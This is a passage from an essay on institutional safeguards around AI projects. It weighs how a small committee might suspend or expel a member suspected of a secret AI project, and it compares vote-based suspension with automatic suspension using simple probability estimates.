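These rules work better in combination. Colleagues are well placed to suspend a member's access because they can act quickly and gain little if the suspended member keeps their vote. A court or independent panel is better placed to expel someone, since its members don't compete with the accused for power. Whoever chose the expelled member could then propose a successor. This arrangement still fails if the courts are too slow or a president controls all three steps.

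### When the evidence changes nothing

A critic of *AI 2040* has pointed out that every safeguard in the plan ultimately depends on a person interpreting evidence. If an inspector finds unexplained computing power, someone must decide whether it is an accounting error or a secret project. The critic observed that the plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to companies and decision-makers who underestimate risks because they want to succeed. In such cases the monitoring works, but the people responsible explain away what it finds. Incentives can discourage deliberate cheating but are less effective against people who honestly persuade themselves that nothing is wrong.

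The objection applies strongly to a small committee, whose members may like the accused, need the accused's vote or fear embarrassment for having missed the plot. They may also have approved some of the suspicious work themselves. The inspectors general case shows a related failure, in which a judge can find an obvious violation and still leave its result in place.

The critic proposes a published standard of conduct under which leaders would promise to tell the truth, take responsibility for their actions and repair the harm they cause. This might help a hesitant regulator report an unwelcome finding, and colleagues could cite it against a regulator who didn't. But it would have little effect on someone who sincerely believes the alarm is false, because they would not think they were breaking the promise.

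A committee could instead require a written answer to every serious alert, copied to the outside bodies that received the alert. Members who dismissed the evidence would have to give a reason that others could check. They would also know that if they were wrong, investigators could later find out who had dismissed it and why.

It could also change what happens when members do nothing. Suppose each of the six colleagues has an independent 50 percent chance of explaining away real evidence. If suspension takes four votes, they will suspend the plotter about 34 percent of the time. If certain findings, such as an unapproved training run, suspend access automatically and four votes are needed to restore it, the suspension will stand about 66 percent of the time.

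The automatic rule also makes false alarms worse. If each colleague has a 30 percent chance of believing a false accusation, a loyal member would have about a 26 percent chance of staying suspended, compared with 7 percent if suspension took four votes. That risk may be acceptable for a few weeks without access to the AI, but it would be far too high for automatic expulsion.
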